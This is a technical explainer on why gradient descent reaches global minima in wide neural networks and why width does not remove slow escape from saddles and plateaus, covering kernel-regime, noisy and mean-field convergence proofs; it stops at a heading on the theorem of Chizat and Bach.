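# Global convergence of wide neural networks under gradient descent, and why width does not remove slow escape from saddles

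## Global minima, saddles and plateaus in wide networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make its outputs match a set of examples. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random weights, measures the error, and repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Theorems guarantee that this procedure reaches the lowest possible error for simple models, but not for neural networks in general. Since 2018, several groups have proved that gradient descent also reaches the lowest error for neural networks that are wide enough. Other groups have studied how long it takes to start making progress from random weights, and width helps much less with that.

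### The network, the loss and the algorithms

Most of these results concern a network with a single layer of hidden neurons. It takes an input x with d coordinates and returns

f(x) = s · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₚσ(wₚ·x)].

Neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ with d entries, where d is the input dimension, and an output weight aᵢ. The width of the network, p, is its number of neurons. The function σ is a fixed non-linearity such as the ReLU, max(t, 0), or the square, t², and s is a scale factor that depends only on p.

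The squared loss on an example x with label y is ½(y − f(x))². The empirical loss is the average of this over the n training examples, and the population loss is its average over the distribution they are drawn from. A large network can bring the empirical loss to zero by memorising labels while its population loss stays high, so it matters which loss a theorem is about.

Gradient descent replaces the weights θ by θ − η∇L(θ) at every step, where the learning rate η sets the step size. As η shrinks to zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called gradient flow, which solves dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Many proofs use gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from one example instead of all n. In one-pass SGD, every step uses a fresh example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples, and the average step follows the negative gradient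 of the population loss. Bach and Chizat (2021) point out in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* that one-pass SGD therefore follows gradient flow on the population loss in the limit of small steps.

The same review explains why networks are harder to optimize than linear models. When the output is linear in the weights, the squared loss is convex, and with a standard penalty on large weights, gradient descent comes within ε of the minimum in a number of steps that grows only as log(1/ε). A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so gradient descent may stop at a point that is not a global minimum. Guarantees of reaching a global minimum that cover all non-convex functions of a given smoothness require computation that grows exponentially with the dimension.

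Theorists call a network overparameterised when it is larger than the task requires, but they use the term in two senses. In the first, the network has more parameters than it needs to fit the n examples. Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) use this sense in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, and their theorem requires the width to grow with n. In the second, the network has more neurons than the network that generated the labels. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024) use this sense in *Escaping mediocrity*, where they train many neurons on labels that one neuron could produce. A network can be overparameterised in one sense but not the other. For example, a two-neuron network with 1,000-dimensional inputs has about 2,000 weights. It has twice as many neurons as a one-neuron target requires, but far too few weights to fit 10,000 arbitrary labels.

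### A saddle and a plateau in two variables

Take a network with one input, one hidden neuron and no non-linearity, so that its output is uvx, and suppose that the right output is x itself. For inputs of unit size the loss is

L(u, v) = ½(1 − uv)².

Every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss and is a global minimum. A point is a local minimum if no nearby point has lower loss, even if a distant point does. This surface has no local minima besides the global ones, but the gradient also vanishes at the origin, where the loss is ½. The origin is a saddle because moving away from it along u = v lowers the loss, while moving along u = −v raises it. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has eigenvalues −1 and +1 there.

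In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) define a strict saddle as a point where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has at least one negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. They proved that gradient descent from a random start, with a small enough fixed step, converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. In the two-weight example, gradient flow converges to the origin only if it starts on the line u = −v.

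Yet the weights can stay near a strict saddle for a long time before they leave it. Under gradient flow they obey du/dt = (1 − uv)v and dv/dt = (1 − uv)u. From these equations *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) derives the relative speed at which the loss shrinks:

−(dL/dt)/L = 2(u² + v²).

At the minimum u = v = 1 this rate is 4. At u = v = 0.01 it is 0.0004, so the loss falls by 0.04 per cent per unit of time. A stretch in which the loss hardly changes is a plateau. The escape time is the time the loss takes to fall by a fixed fraction of its plateau value.

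The escape time is easy to compute on the line u = v = z, where the two equations reduce to dz/dt = z(1 − z²). This is a form of the logistic equation, which the survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) also uses to explain slow starts in deeper networks. While z is small, it grows like eᵗ. From a start at z₀, the product uv reaches ½ after ½ ln((1 − z₀²)/z₀²) units of time, which is very nearly ln(1/z₀) for small z₀. This takes 2.3 units from z₀ = 0.1, 4.6 from 0.01 and 6.9 from 0.001, so starting ten times closer to the saddle adds about 2.3 units.

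The length of the wait depends on the initial weights as well as the loss surface. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, and the rate above is always at least 2|u² − v²|. At u = 1, v = 0, the loss is ½, the same as at the origin, but it starts to fall immediately, at a rate of at least 2.

The kind of saddle matters even more. Adding one layer changes the loss to ½(1 − uvr)². All second derivatives are zero at the origin, so the saddle is no longer strict. Starting from u = v = r = 0.01, the product takes about 99 units of time to reach ½, compared with 4.6 for two factors. The escape time grows like 1/z₀ rather than log(1/z₀).

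### Teachers, students and overlaps

Large networks often start close to a saddle simply because they have many inputs. Theorists show this in the teacher–student set-up, in which one network, the teacher, generates the labels and another, the student, learns from them. The simplest teacher is a single-index target,

y = g(w⋆·x) + noise,

whose label depends on x only through its component along one hidden direction w⋆. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, so nothing in their distribution gives w⋆ away. If w⋆ and a student's weight vector w both have length one, their inner product m = w·w⋆ is the overlap. It is 0 when the vectors are perpendicular and ±1 when the student has found the direction, up to sign.

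A random w has almost no overlap with w⋆. If we choose coordinates so that w⋆ is the first axis, m is the first coordinate of w. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so m² is 1/d on average and m is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 for d = 10,000 and 0.001 for d = 1,000,000. The probability that a random vector exceeds any fixed positive overlap is exponentially small in d (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020, *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*). Adding neurons is therefore unlikely to produce one that starts out well aligned, unless their number is exponential in d.

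Arnaboldi and colleagues work this out for the target y = (w⋆·x)², a problem known as phase retrieval. If the student is a single neuron with the same square activation and a weight vector of fixed length, the population loss, excluding noise, is 2(1 − m²). At m = 0 the gradient is zero, and the Hessian has d − 1 zero eigenvalues and one negative eigenvalue, in the direction of w⋆. With the length fixed, this point is the maximum of the loss, but it counts as a strict saddle under the definition Lee and colleagues use, which requires only a negative eigenvalue. Arnaboldi and colleagues compare the loss surface to a golf course with one hole. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical random start has a loss of 1.9998, compared with 2 at the saddle.

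### How flat the start is

The Hermite expansion of g shows which other targets have a steeper start. The Hermite polynomials are 1, t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t and so on, with one for each degree, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero when t is a standard Gaussian variable. The k-th Hermite coefficient of g, cₖ = E[g(t)hₖ(t)], measures how much hₖ contributes to g, where hₖ is the polynomial of degree k, rescaled so that its square averages 1.

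For a student neuron with the same g as the teacher, Ben Arous and colleagues showed that the population loss depends on the overlap alone. With the factor ½ and without the noise, it is

c₁²(1 − m) + c₂²(1 − m²) + c₃²(1 − m³) + …

For g(t) = t², only the k = 2 term remains, with c₂² = 2, which gives 2(1 − m²) again. Near m = 0, the lowest power of m with a non-zero coefficient dominates. Its degree, the smallest k ≥ 1 with cₖ ≠ 0, is the information exponent.

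| Target g(t) | Written in Hermite polynomials | Information exponent | Slope of the loss near m = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | 1 | constant |
| t² | (t² − 1) + 1 | 2 | proportional to m |
| t³ | (t³ − 3t) + 3t | 1 | constant |
| t³ − 3t | t³ − 3t | 3 | proportional to m² |

The exponent can be hard to guess from a function's formula. The ReLU has exponent 1 and the absolute value has exponent 2, but t²e^(−t²), which is symmetric like the absolute value, has exponent 4, according to *Improved high-dimensional estimation with Langevin dynamics and stochastic weight averaging* (2026).

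With exponent 1, the slope pulls the student steadily towards w⋆ even at zero overlap. With exponent 2, the pull is proportional to the overlap m, so m grows exponentially from its tiny starting value, as z did in the loss ½(1 − uv)². With exponent 3, the pull is proportional to m², and the start resembles that of the three-factor loss. For one-pass SGD on a single neuron, Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed is of order d for exponent 1, d log d for exponent 2 and d^(k−1) for any larger exponent k, up to logarithmic factors. Subtracting 3t from the target t³ raises the exponent from 1 to 3, and so raises the number of examples needed from order d to order d², up to the same factors.

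These figures hold for SGD on the original labels. An algorithm may transform the labels before it runs SGD, and the transformed target can have a smaller information exponent. The smallest information exponent achievable by any such transformation is called the generative exponent.

### Two ways to scale the output

The choice of the factor s in front of the network matters. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) writes the two usual choices as s = p^(−γ), with γ = ½ or γ = 1.

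Suppose the output weights start with random signs. The p terms of the sum then largely cancel and leave a total of size √p, so s = 1/√p gives an initial output of order one. Changing each neuron by about 1/√p is enough to shift that output by order one if the changes all affect it in the same direction. This scaling leads to the kernel regime, in which the weights barely move and the network behaves like a linear model around its starting point. With s = 1/p, the output is an average over neurons, which cannot change much unless the neurons do. This leads to the mean-field regime, in which each neuron moves substantially during training.

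*Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (2025) describes a trade-off between provable convergence rates and feature learning. In the kernel regime, gradient descent provably approaches a global minimum at a linear rate (the error shrinks by a constant factor per step), but the features, the functions σ(wᵢ·x) that the neurons compute, hardly change. In the mean-field regime the features do change, but most convergence results give no rate.

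### Where training ends and when it begins

Whether width helps gradient descent depends on whether the question is where training ends, which global convergence theorems address, or how long it takes to start making progress, which escape times measure. Bach and Chizat show that if gradient flow on an infinitely wide network converges, then under suitable conditions on the initialization and activation it converges to a global minimum. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends this to more activations and to a single attention layer, also assuming that the flow converges. Neither result gives a running time. Bach and Chizat state that they have no estimate of performance as a function of time, and no estimate of the necessary width that avoids exponential growth with training time.

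Global convergence is compatible with a long plateau. In the two-weight example, almost every start ends at a global minimum, but a start at u = v = z₀ still takes a time of about ln(1/z₀) to leave the plateau. If z₀ is 1/√d, the size of a random overlap, this time is about ½ ln d. For phase retrieval, Arnaboldi and colleagues find that the escape time grows logarithmically with d at every width, and that extra neurons reduce it only by a constant factor. They contrast this with global convergence, where they accept that overparameterisation can help a great deal, citing the review by Bach and Chizat.

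Convergence theorems that give a rate are harder to reconcile with long plateaus. Tsipory and colleagues study gradient flow with added noise on a fixed training set. They bound the expected loss by a term that decays exponentially from the start, down to a floor that depends on the noise and the width. In the standard parameterisation, the decay rate is proportional to the width divided by n. This bound rules out a long plateau, whereas Arnaboldi and colleagues find one at every width. But the settings differ in the loss (empirical or population), the target, the number of neurons per example, the scaling of the output and the computation needed per unit of time. How much width helps depends on which of these differences removes the plateau.

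## Convergence because wide networks stay close to their starting weights

On a plateau, the gradient is small while the loss is still large. A wide enough network never reaches one on a fixed training set, because the size of its gradient stays at least proportional to its error throughout training. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proved this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Many later proofs follow the same outline.

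### From weights to predictions

Their network uses the scale factor s = 1/√p. The weight vectors start as standard Gaussian vectors, the output weights are random signs, and training changes only the weight vectors. The inputs have length one, the labels are bounded, and the loss is the sum (rather than the average) of ½(y − f(x))² over the n examples.

The proof follows the n predictions instead of the pd weights. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the residual on example i, and r the vector of all n residuals. Under gradient flow, the chain rule gives

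dr/dt = −H(t) r,

where H(t) is an n × n matrix with entries

Hᵢⱼ(t) = (xᵢ·xⱼ) × (the fraction of neurons active on both xᵢ and xⱼ at time t).

A ReLU neuron is active on x if w·x ≥ 0. The entry Hᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of the predictions on examples i and j, so it measures how much a step that corrects the prediction on example j also changes the prediction on example i. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this matrix earlier in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel and showed that it describes training over any finite time in the limit of infinite width. Du and colleagues needed a result that holds at finite width for unlimited training time.

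If H were constant, the residual would obey a linear equation, and its component along each eigenvector of H would decay at the rate of the corresponding eigenvalue. A changing H does no harm as long as its smallest eigenvalue stays above some μ > 0. In that case

d‖r‖²/dt = −2 r·Hr ≤ −2μ‖r‖²,

and the squared error falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt). The non-convexity of the loss matters only because H changes as the weights move, and that change could push an eigenvalue to zero.

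The neurons start as independent random draws, so as p grows, the fraction active on both of two unit inputs at angle θ approaches (π − θ)/2π. The matrix H(0) therefore approaches a fixed matrix H^∞ with entries cos θ · (π − θ)/2π, which depend only on the inputs, not the labels. The smallest eigenvalue of H^∞, λ, sets the speed of training in the theorem. Du and colleagues proved that λ is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel.

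### Two examples

With two inputs at angle θ, H^∞ has ½ on the diagonal and c = cos θ · (π − θ)/2π off it. Its eigenvalues are ½ + c, which sets how fast the sum of the two residuals shrinks, and ½ − c, which does the same for their difference. If the network starts with output zero on both inputs and the kernel stays at H^∞, the error depends only on the sum when the labels are equal and only on the difference when they are opposite. The last two columns give the time the squared error takes to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value.

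| Angle | ½ − c | Neurons active on exactly one input | Time, equal labels | Time, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.5 | 50% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 60° | 0.333 | 33% | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| 10° | 0.035 | 5.6% | 2.4 | 66 |
| 1° | 0.0029 | 0.56% | 2.3 | 807 |

When two nearly identical inputs have the same label, fitting one also improves the fit on the other. When they have opposite labels, fitting one worsens the fit on the other, and the network can separate them quickly only through neurons that are active on one input but not the other. If the inputs are 1° apart, an average of one neuron in 180 meets this condition at initialization. A network of 50 neurons has about a three-quarters chance of having no such neurons, in which case the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix is nearly 40 times smaller than the infinite-width value. Some width is therefore needed even at initialization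 to keep this eigenvalue from being too small.

### Why the kernel hardly changes

Du and colleagues first show that if p is at least of order (n²/λ²) log(n/δ), then with probability 1 − δ over the random starting weights, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ.

During training, H changes only when a neuron switches between active and inactive on some example. A neuron that moves at most a distance R can change state on xᵢ only if w(0)·xᵢ was within R of zero. Since w(0)·xᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable, this has probability below R. The possible changes over all n² entries of H add up to order n²R/δ, so the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ/2 as long as no neuron moves further than about δλ/n².

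The gradient for a single neuron carries the factor 1/√p, and the neuron's speed is at most √(n/p)·‖r‖. While the smallest eigenvalue is above λ/2, ‖r‖ shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt/2), so the neuron travels at most 2√n‖r(0)‖/(λ√p), even over infinite time. Since ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n, this bound is of order n/(λ√p).

The reasoning looks circular. The error shrinks quickly because the kernel is stable, the kernel is stable because the neurons barely move, and the neurons barely move because the error shrinks quickly. Width breaks the circle. Suppose that n/(λ√p) is smaller than the permitted distance, and consider the first moment at which some neuron reaches that distance. Up to that moment all the bounds hold, and they place the neuron strictly inside it. So the moment never comes, and for all t

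‖r(t)‖² ≤ e^(−λt) ‖r(0)‖².

Leaving δ aside, the condition n/(λ√p) < λ/n² means p > n⁶/λ⁴. With δ included, the theorem requires a width of order n⁶/(λ⁴δ³). The same width suffices for gradient descent with a learning rate η of order λ/n², where each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ/2. Reducing the squared error to a fraction ε of its starting value then takes at most on the order of (n²/λ²) log(1/ε) steps. Training both layers under gradient flow increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor. An earlier theorem by Li and Liang (2018) required a width that grew with the target accuracy, so it guaranteed zero loss only at infinite width.

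Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random unit inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. In the wider networks the loss fell faster, fewer neurons switched, and the neuron that moved furthest moved less. These results agree with the proof, even though the networks were far narrower than the theorem requires. Its required width grows as n⁶, which is 10¹⁸ for 1,000 inputs.

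### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, put the argument in a form that does not depend on the network. A loss L whose lowest possible value is zero satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality in a region, with constant μ > 0, if

½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

at every point of the region. Under gradient flow dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so inside the region the loss falls at least as fast as e^(−2μt). For the squared loss summed over the examples, ‖∇L‖² equals r·Kr, where K is the tangent kernel, and the inequality holds with μ equal to the smallest eigenvalue that K takes in the region. In these terms, Du and colleagues proved that a wide network satisfies the inequality with μ = λ/2 in a neighbourhood of its start that contains the whole training path.

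The inequality rules out saddles and bad local minima in the region. Wherever the gradient is zero, the left side is zero, so L must also be zero and the point is a global minimum.

This convergence does not depend on convexity. When a network has more weights than examples, its zero-loss points typically form a curved surface, and Liu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of such a point.

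The loss surface as a whole still has saddles. For the two-weight loss ½(1 − uv)², the tangent kernel is the single number u² + v², so the inequality holds with constant μ everywhere outside a circle of radius √μ centred on the saddle at the origin. A random start of a wide network resembles the point u = 1, v = 0, well away from the saddle. Liu and colleagues explain why by counting dimensions. With P weights and n examples, the points where the kernel has a zero eigenvalue typically form a set of dimension n − 1 in the P-dimensional weight space. In the two-weight example, this set is a single point.

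Training has to stay away from that set. Let Λ be an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue of the kernel. Liu and colleagues proved that if the inequality holds in a ball of radius 2√Λ‖r(0)‖/μ around the starting weights, then the ball contains a point of zero loss, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to such a point at a geometric rate. They proved a similar result for mini-batch SGD that holds with high probability.

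Liu and colleagues also showed that a nearly constant kernel is sufficient but not necessary for the inequality to hold. If a wide network's output passes through one more non-linearity, the kernel can change substantially during training, but the inequality still holds as long as the slope of that non-linearity stays away from zero. Their theorems cover deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. The theorems don't cover ReLU networks because the proofs use second derivatives, but Liu and colleagues expect the same results to hold for them.

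### How much width the argument needs

The sixth power of n comes from crude estimates, as Du and colleagues acknowledged. They bounded the change in H by adding up all n² entries, but the Frobenius norm, which is at most n times the largest entry, gives a tighter bound. With a sharper probability estimate for the individual entries as well, the neurons may move about λ/n instead of λ/n². The condition n/(λ√p) < λ/n then gives p > n⁴/λ⁴.

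For a network with a smooth activation, one hidden layer and fixed output weights of ±1, the second derivatives of the output are of order 1/√p, and the conditions of Liu and colleagues require a width of order n²Λ²/λ⁴. The largest eigenvalue Λ can be of order n when the inputs are strongly correlated, which gives n⁴/λ⁴ again. If the inputs are spread out enough for Λ to stay bounded, the required width falls to order n²/λ⁴, so a quadratic width depends on the data as well as on a better proof.

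In their survey of earlier results, Tsipory and colleagues leave out constants, logarithms and the dependence on λ and on depth. The last column below gives the value of the remaining power for 10,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. These values are for comparing the theorems and are not actual thresholds.

| Result | Network | Width | n = 10,000, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2018) | one hidden layer | n⁶ | 10²⁴ |
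| Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2019) | deep | n²⁴ | 10⁹⁶ |
| Du, Lee and others (2019) | deep | n⁴ | 10¹⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) | one hidden layer | n²/d | 100,000 |
| Song and others (2021) | one hidden layer | n^(5/3)/d | about 4,600 |
| Montanari and Zhong (2022) | one hidden layer | n/d | 10 |

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song extended the argument to SGD and to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional and residual ones. They assume that any two inputs are at least some fixed distance apart. The loss again falls exponentially, and the required width is polynomial in the number of examples and the depth. The exponent on the number of examples is 24, but this matters less than the fact that polynomial width is enough at any depth.

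For one hidden layer, the later results are easier to compare by the number of weights they require, pd. That number fell from n⁶d to n², then to n^(5/3), and finally to about n. It cannot fall much further, because a network needs roughly n parameters to fit n arbitrary labels. But the last result holds only for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, and only if the network multiplies its output by a large factor, which keeps it close to its linear approximation.

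### A few dozen neurons for nearly orthogonal inputs

All these widths are at least polynomial in n for a fixed input dimension. In *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025) proved convergence with only p ≥ 4 log(n/ε) ReLU neurons, with probability 1 − ε over the random starting weights. For 1,000 examples and ε = 0.01, that is 47 neurons. They average the neurons' outputs (s = 1/p), train both layers, and allow large or small starting weights.

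When the inputs are almost orthogonal, the kernel is almost diagonal. The diagonal entry for an example is positive as long as at least one neuron with a non-zero output weight is active on it. A convergence proof for such inputs therefore only has to show that one such neuron stays active for each example, and does not need the kernel to stay near its starting value.

At the start, a given neuron is active on example i and has an output weight of the right sign with probability ¼. The probability that none of the p neurons meets both conditions is (¾)^p, so the probability that this happens for at least one of the n examples is at most n(¾)^p. Keeping this bound small requires a width that grows only logarithmically with n. During training, the neuron with the right sign that responds most strongly to an example cannot become inactive on it. For example, if the network's prediction is too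 low, the gradient increases the neuron's response.

The output weights must not reach zero either. Dana and colleagues ensure this by starting each neuron with |a| at least as large as ‖w‖. Gradient flow keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant, just as it keeps u² − v² constant in the two-weight example, so an output weight that starts this large never changes sign. Default initializations in common software do not satisfy this condition, and Dana and colleagues give an example in which training fails without it.

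The theorem requires few neurons but many weights. For random inputs, d must be at least of order n², so each neuron has more weights than there are examples. With 1,000 examples, the 47 neurons would have tens of millions of weights in total, or more if the theorem's unspecified constant is large. The total number of weights required is of order n² log n, slightly more than Oymak and Soltanolkotabi require.

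The guaranteed rate is of order 1/n for the average loss. This is no faster than the kernel result, because dividing the loss of Du and colleagues by n turns their rate λ into λ/n. For exactly orthogonal inputs, Dana and colleagues showed that the rate late in training is between order 1/n and order 1/√n, and their experiments suggest 1/√n.

Other experiments suggest that the condition on the dimension is too strict. In 100 dimensions, where the theorem covers on the order of ten examples, networks with a width proportional to log n almost always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100. The threshold grew in proportion to d rather than √d. Dana and colleagues also point out that networks with zero loss still exist for some sample sizes above the threshold, but gradient descent fails to find them. Greater width is supposed to prevent this kind of failure.

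### Noise instead of closeness to the start

Noise pushes weights away from their starting values, which conflicts with a proof that confines them there. Tsipory and colleagues instead use noise to protect the kernel. They add noise of strength proportional to 1/β to gradient flow, along with an L2 penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. They choose the penalty so that, without training data, the noise and penalty together would leave the weights' starting distribution unchanged. With data, the long-run distribution is the starting distribution multiplied by e^(−βL) and rescaled, where L is now the average loss over the examples.

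This form limits how far the distribution of the weights can drift at any time during training, because the divergence between the current and long-run distributions can never increase, much as in the second law of thermodynamics. An event that is exponentially unlikely at the start therefore remains unlikely throughout training. This argument does not require individual weights to stay near their initial values. Tsipory and colleagues apply it to the event that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is too low. The probability of this event at the start shrinks exponentially once the width exceeds order n/λ₁, up to logarithmic factors, where λ₁ measures how distinguishable the inputs are after one random layer of neurons.

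The theorem requires β to be at least of order n/λ₁ and the width to be at least of order βn/λ₁, up to logarithms. Under the standard parameterisation, in which the output is an unscaled sum (s = 1), the expected loss then satisfies

E L(t) ≤ (E L(0) − L_∞) e^(−cλ₁pt/n) + L_∞

for some constant c. The floor L_∞ is of order n/β for one hidden layer and n²/β for deeper networks, plus a term that vanishes exponentially once the width is well above βn. The inequality itself allows for changes in the kernel, but the factor p in the rate reflects the scaling: with an unscaled sum, the kernel grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

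To bring the floor down to a small constant, β must be of order n and the width of order n² for one hidden layer, or n² and n³ respectively for deeper networks. With 10,000 examples and a target of 0.01, one hidden layer would need a β of about a million and about 10¹⁰ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithms. This width is more than the best noiseless proofs require, and Tsipory and colleagues regard the gap for one hidden layer as intrinsic to their method. Their progress is in the rate, which does not depend on β. In most earlier analyses that used noise to let the weights travel far, the rate deteriorated exponentially as the noise was reduced.

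For networks with one hidden layer, the floor disappears if the noise stops after a time of order n/(λ₁p), up to logarithms, and training continues with ordinary gradient flow. The loss then converges to zero with probability approaching one as n grows. In the standard parameterisation, this requires a width of order n², up to logarithms, and an input dimension that grows more slowly than √n.

Tsipory and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer at three noise levels and without noise. With noise, the output gradients turned substantially away from their initial directions, and the loss levelled off at values proportional to 1/β. So a network can leave the kernel regime while its kernel stays well conditioned. The experiments did not measure whether the changed features predict new examples better.

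### Theorems for general architectures

The theorem of Tsipory and colleagues covers fully connected networks of any fixed depth. It assumes smooth activations, which must be bounded in the last hidden layer, inputs of equal length, and bounded labels. Jakhmola (2025), in *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures*, aims at far greater generality with much weaker assumptions. The network may be convolutional, residual or a graph network, among others. Its activation must be piecewise polynomial and zero at only finitely many points, as the leaky ReLU is, and it needs only as many weights as there are output values to fit. If the inputs and the starting weights come from continuous distributions, the theorem states that with probability one

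L(t) ≤ e^(−2λ₀t) L(0) for all t between 0 and T.

According to the proof, the tangent kernel has a zero eigenvalue only on a set of weights with probability zero, and training does not move the weights into that set. λ₀ is then the smallest eigenvalue the kernel reaches between times 0 and T.

The bound is weak because λ₀ depends on T. If the smallest eigenvalue drifts towards zero during training, λ₀ shrinks as T grows, and the loss need not approach zero. Almost any decreasing loss satisfies a bound of this form. For example, a loss that quickly falls from 1 to ½ and then stays near ½ forever satisfies it with λ₀ = 0.35/T. The bound therefore excludes neither bad local minima nor plateaus. In the two-weight example, it holds from almost every starting point, but its rate is close to zero near the saddle.

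Jakhmola also extends the result to the ordinary ReLU by treating it as a limit of other activations, but this extension cannot hold as stated. A network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on one example with a non-zero label, is a counterexample. With probability ½ the neuron starts inactive on the example, so its gradient is zero and the loss never changes. The network has more than enough weights, but it lacks the width that makes such a start unlikely. The hard part of the kernel argument is proving a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue that holds for all time, and so far every proof of such a bound has needed many neurons, special data or both.

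### What the argument assumes

The kernel proof allows any labels, but it is sensitive to the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue of H^∞, λ, cannot exceed the smallest eigenvalue of the 2×2 submatrix for any pair of examples, so one pair of near-duplicates limits λ for the whole training set. If two inputs are 1° apart, λ is at most 0.0029, and the factor 1/λ⁴ in the width required by Du and colleagues is at least 1.5 × 10¹⁰. The same limit on λ holds when the two inputs have the same label, even though the table above shows that the network fits them quickly in that case. The guarantee covers the worst possible labels, so actual training can be much faster than it implies.

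The proof depends just as much on the output scale, s = 1/√p. With s = 1/p, typical neurons have to move a distance of order one, which is more than the λ/n² that the proof by Du and colleagues allows, and adding neurons does not help. Tsipory and colleagues face the same limit, because with s = 1/p their method would need β to exceed order np and p to exceed order βn, which is impossible. Dana and colleagues prove exponential convergence with s = 1/p, but only for nearly orthogonal inputs. Mean-field proofs for general data use a different argument.

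All these theorems concern the training loss on a fixed set of n examples, and none of them extends to the population loss simply by letting n grow. The n × n tangent kernel has rank at most equal to the number of weights, so when there are more examples than weights, its smallest eigenvalue is zero at every setting of the weights. This is true of the two-neuron network, which has 2,000 weights and 10,000 examples. One-pass SGD has no upper limit on the number of examples, so the kernel argument eventually stops applying to a network of fixed width. It continues to apply to a network that grows along with n, but how many examples such a network needs to predict well is a separate question.

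The guarantee also covers pure memorisation. Du and colleagues used random numbers, unrelated to the inputs, as labels in their experiments, and the theorem guarantees that a wide enough network fits them at the same rate λ as labels that follow a rule. Tsipory and colleagues use random labels to explain why their β must be at least of order n. If β were smaller, there would be more noise, and a known bound implies that the training loss and the population loss would then agree as n grows. A network that fitted random labels would therefore also have to predict the random labels of unseen examples, which is impossible.

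## Convergence because the neurons cover every direction

The kernel proofs cover only a fixed training set, and most of them rely on each neuron staying close to its starting weights. The mean-field argument, which uses the scale factor s = 1/p, lets neurons move far from their starting weights and also covers the population loss. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved its main theorem in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*. Training can settle above the minimum only if no neuron points in a direction that would lower the loss, which cannot happen if the neurons start out covering every direction.

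### The network as a distribution of neurons

A neuron is a point (a, w) in a space with d + 1 coordinates, and a network of width p is a cloud of p such points. As p grows, the cloud approaches a continuous distribution μ, and the output of the network becomes

f_μ(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) dμ(a, w).

This output is linear in μ. If we pool the neurons of two networks in equal shares, the pooled network's output is the average of theirs. Since the squared loss is convex in the output, the pooled network's loss is at most the average of the two losses. The loss F(μ) is therefore convex in μ for any activation and any data. Averaging the two networks' weights instead does not guarantee this bound on the loss.

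During training, each neuron moves downhill on the potential

V_μ(a, w) = −E[(y − f_μ(x)) · aσ(w·x)],

where E is the average over the training set or the population. The potential is the rate at which the loss changes when a small amount of the neuron (a, w) joins the network. It is negative if that neuron's output would help to correct the current error. Each neuron has velocity −∇V_μ, once the flow is sped up by a factor of p to compensate for the factor 1/p in its gradient. The distribution then obeys the mean-field equation

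∂μ/∂t = ∇·(μ∇V_μ).

The density of a fluid obeys the same kind of equation, in which mass flows from place to place without appearing or disappearing. V_μ depends on μ, so this landscape changes as the neurons move. Chizat and Bach proved that a finite network with a random start approaches a solution of this equation over any fixed time period as p goes to infinity.

### Why convexity is not enough

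Every local minimum of a convex function is global, but the convexity of the loss under mixing of neuron distributions does not guarantee that gradient flow reaches the minimum. Moving from one distribution towards another along a mixture means removing neurons in one place and creating them in another, while gradient flow can only move neurons continuously. The loss is typically not convex along paths that transport the neurons, and Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026) describe this as the key obstruction in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*.

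Training can get stuck when the neurons don't cover every direction. Take two training points in the plane, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−1, 0), both with label 1, and a ReLU network whose neurons all point into the right half of the plane and already fit x₁ perfectly. No neuron is active on x₂, so the network outputs 0 there and the average loss is ¼. The gradient is zero for every neuron, because the error on x₁ is zero and no neuron responds to x₂. Adding a few neurons that point left would lower the loss, but gradient descent doesn't move the existing neurons to that side.

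In this state the potential is −½ a max(w·x₂, 0), which is zero for every neuron pointing right and negative for a neuron that points left with a positive output weight. A stationary point like this one only requires the potential to have zero slope wherever there are neurons. A global minimum also requires it to be non-negative everywhere else, since adding neurons where it is negative would lower the loss. Chizat and Bach used the convexity of F to show the converse, that no other distribution has a lower loss if the potential is zero at every neuron and negative nowhere.

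### The theorem of Chizat and Bach

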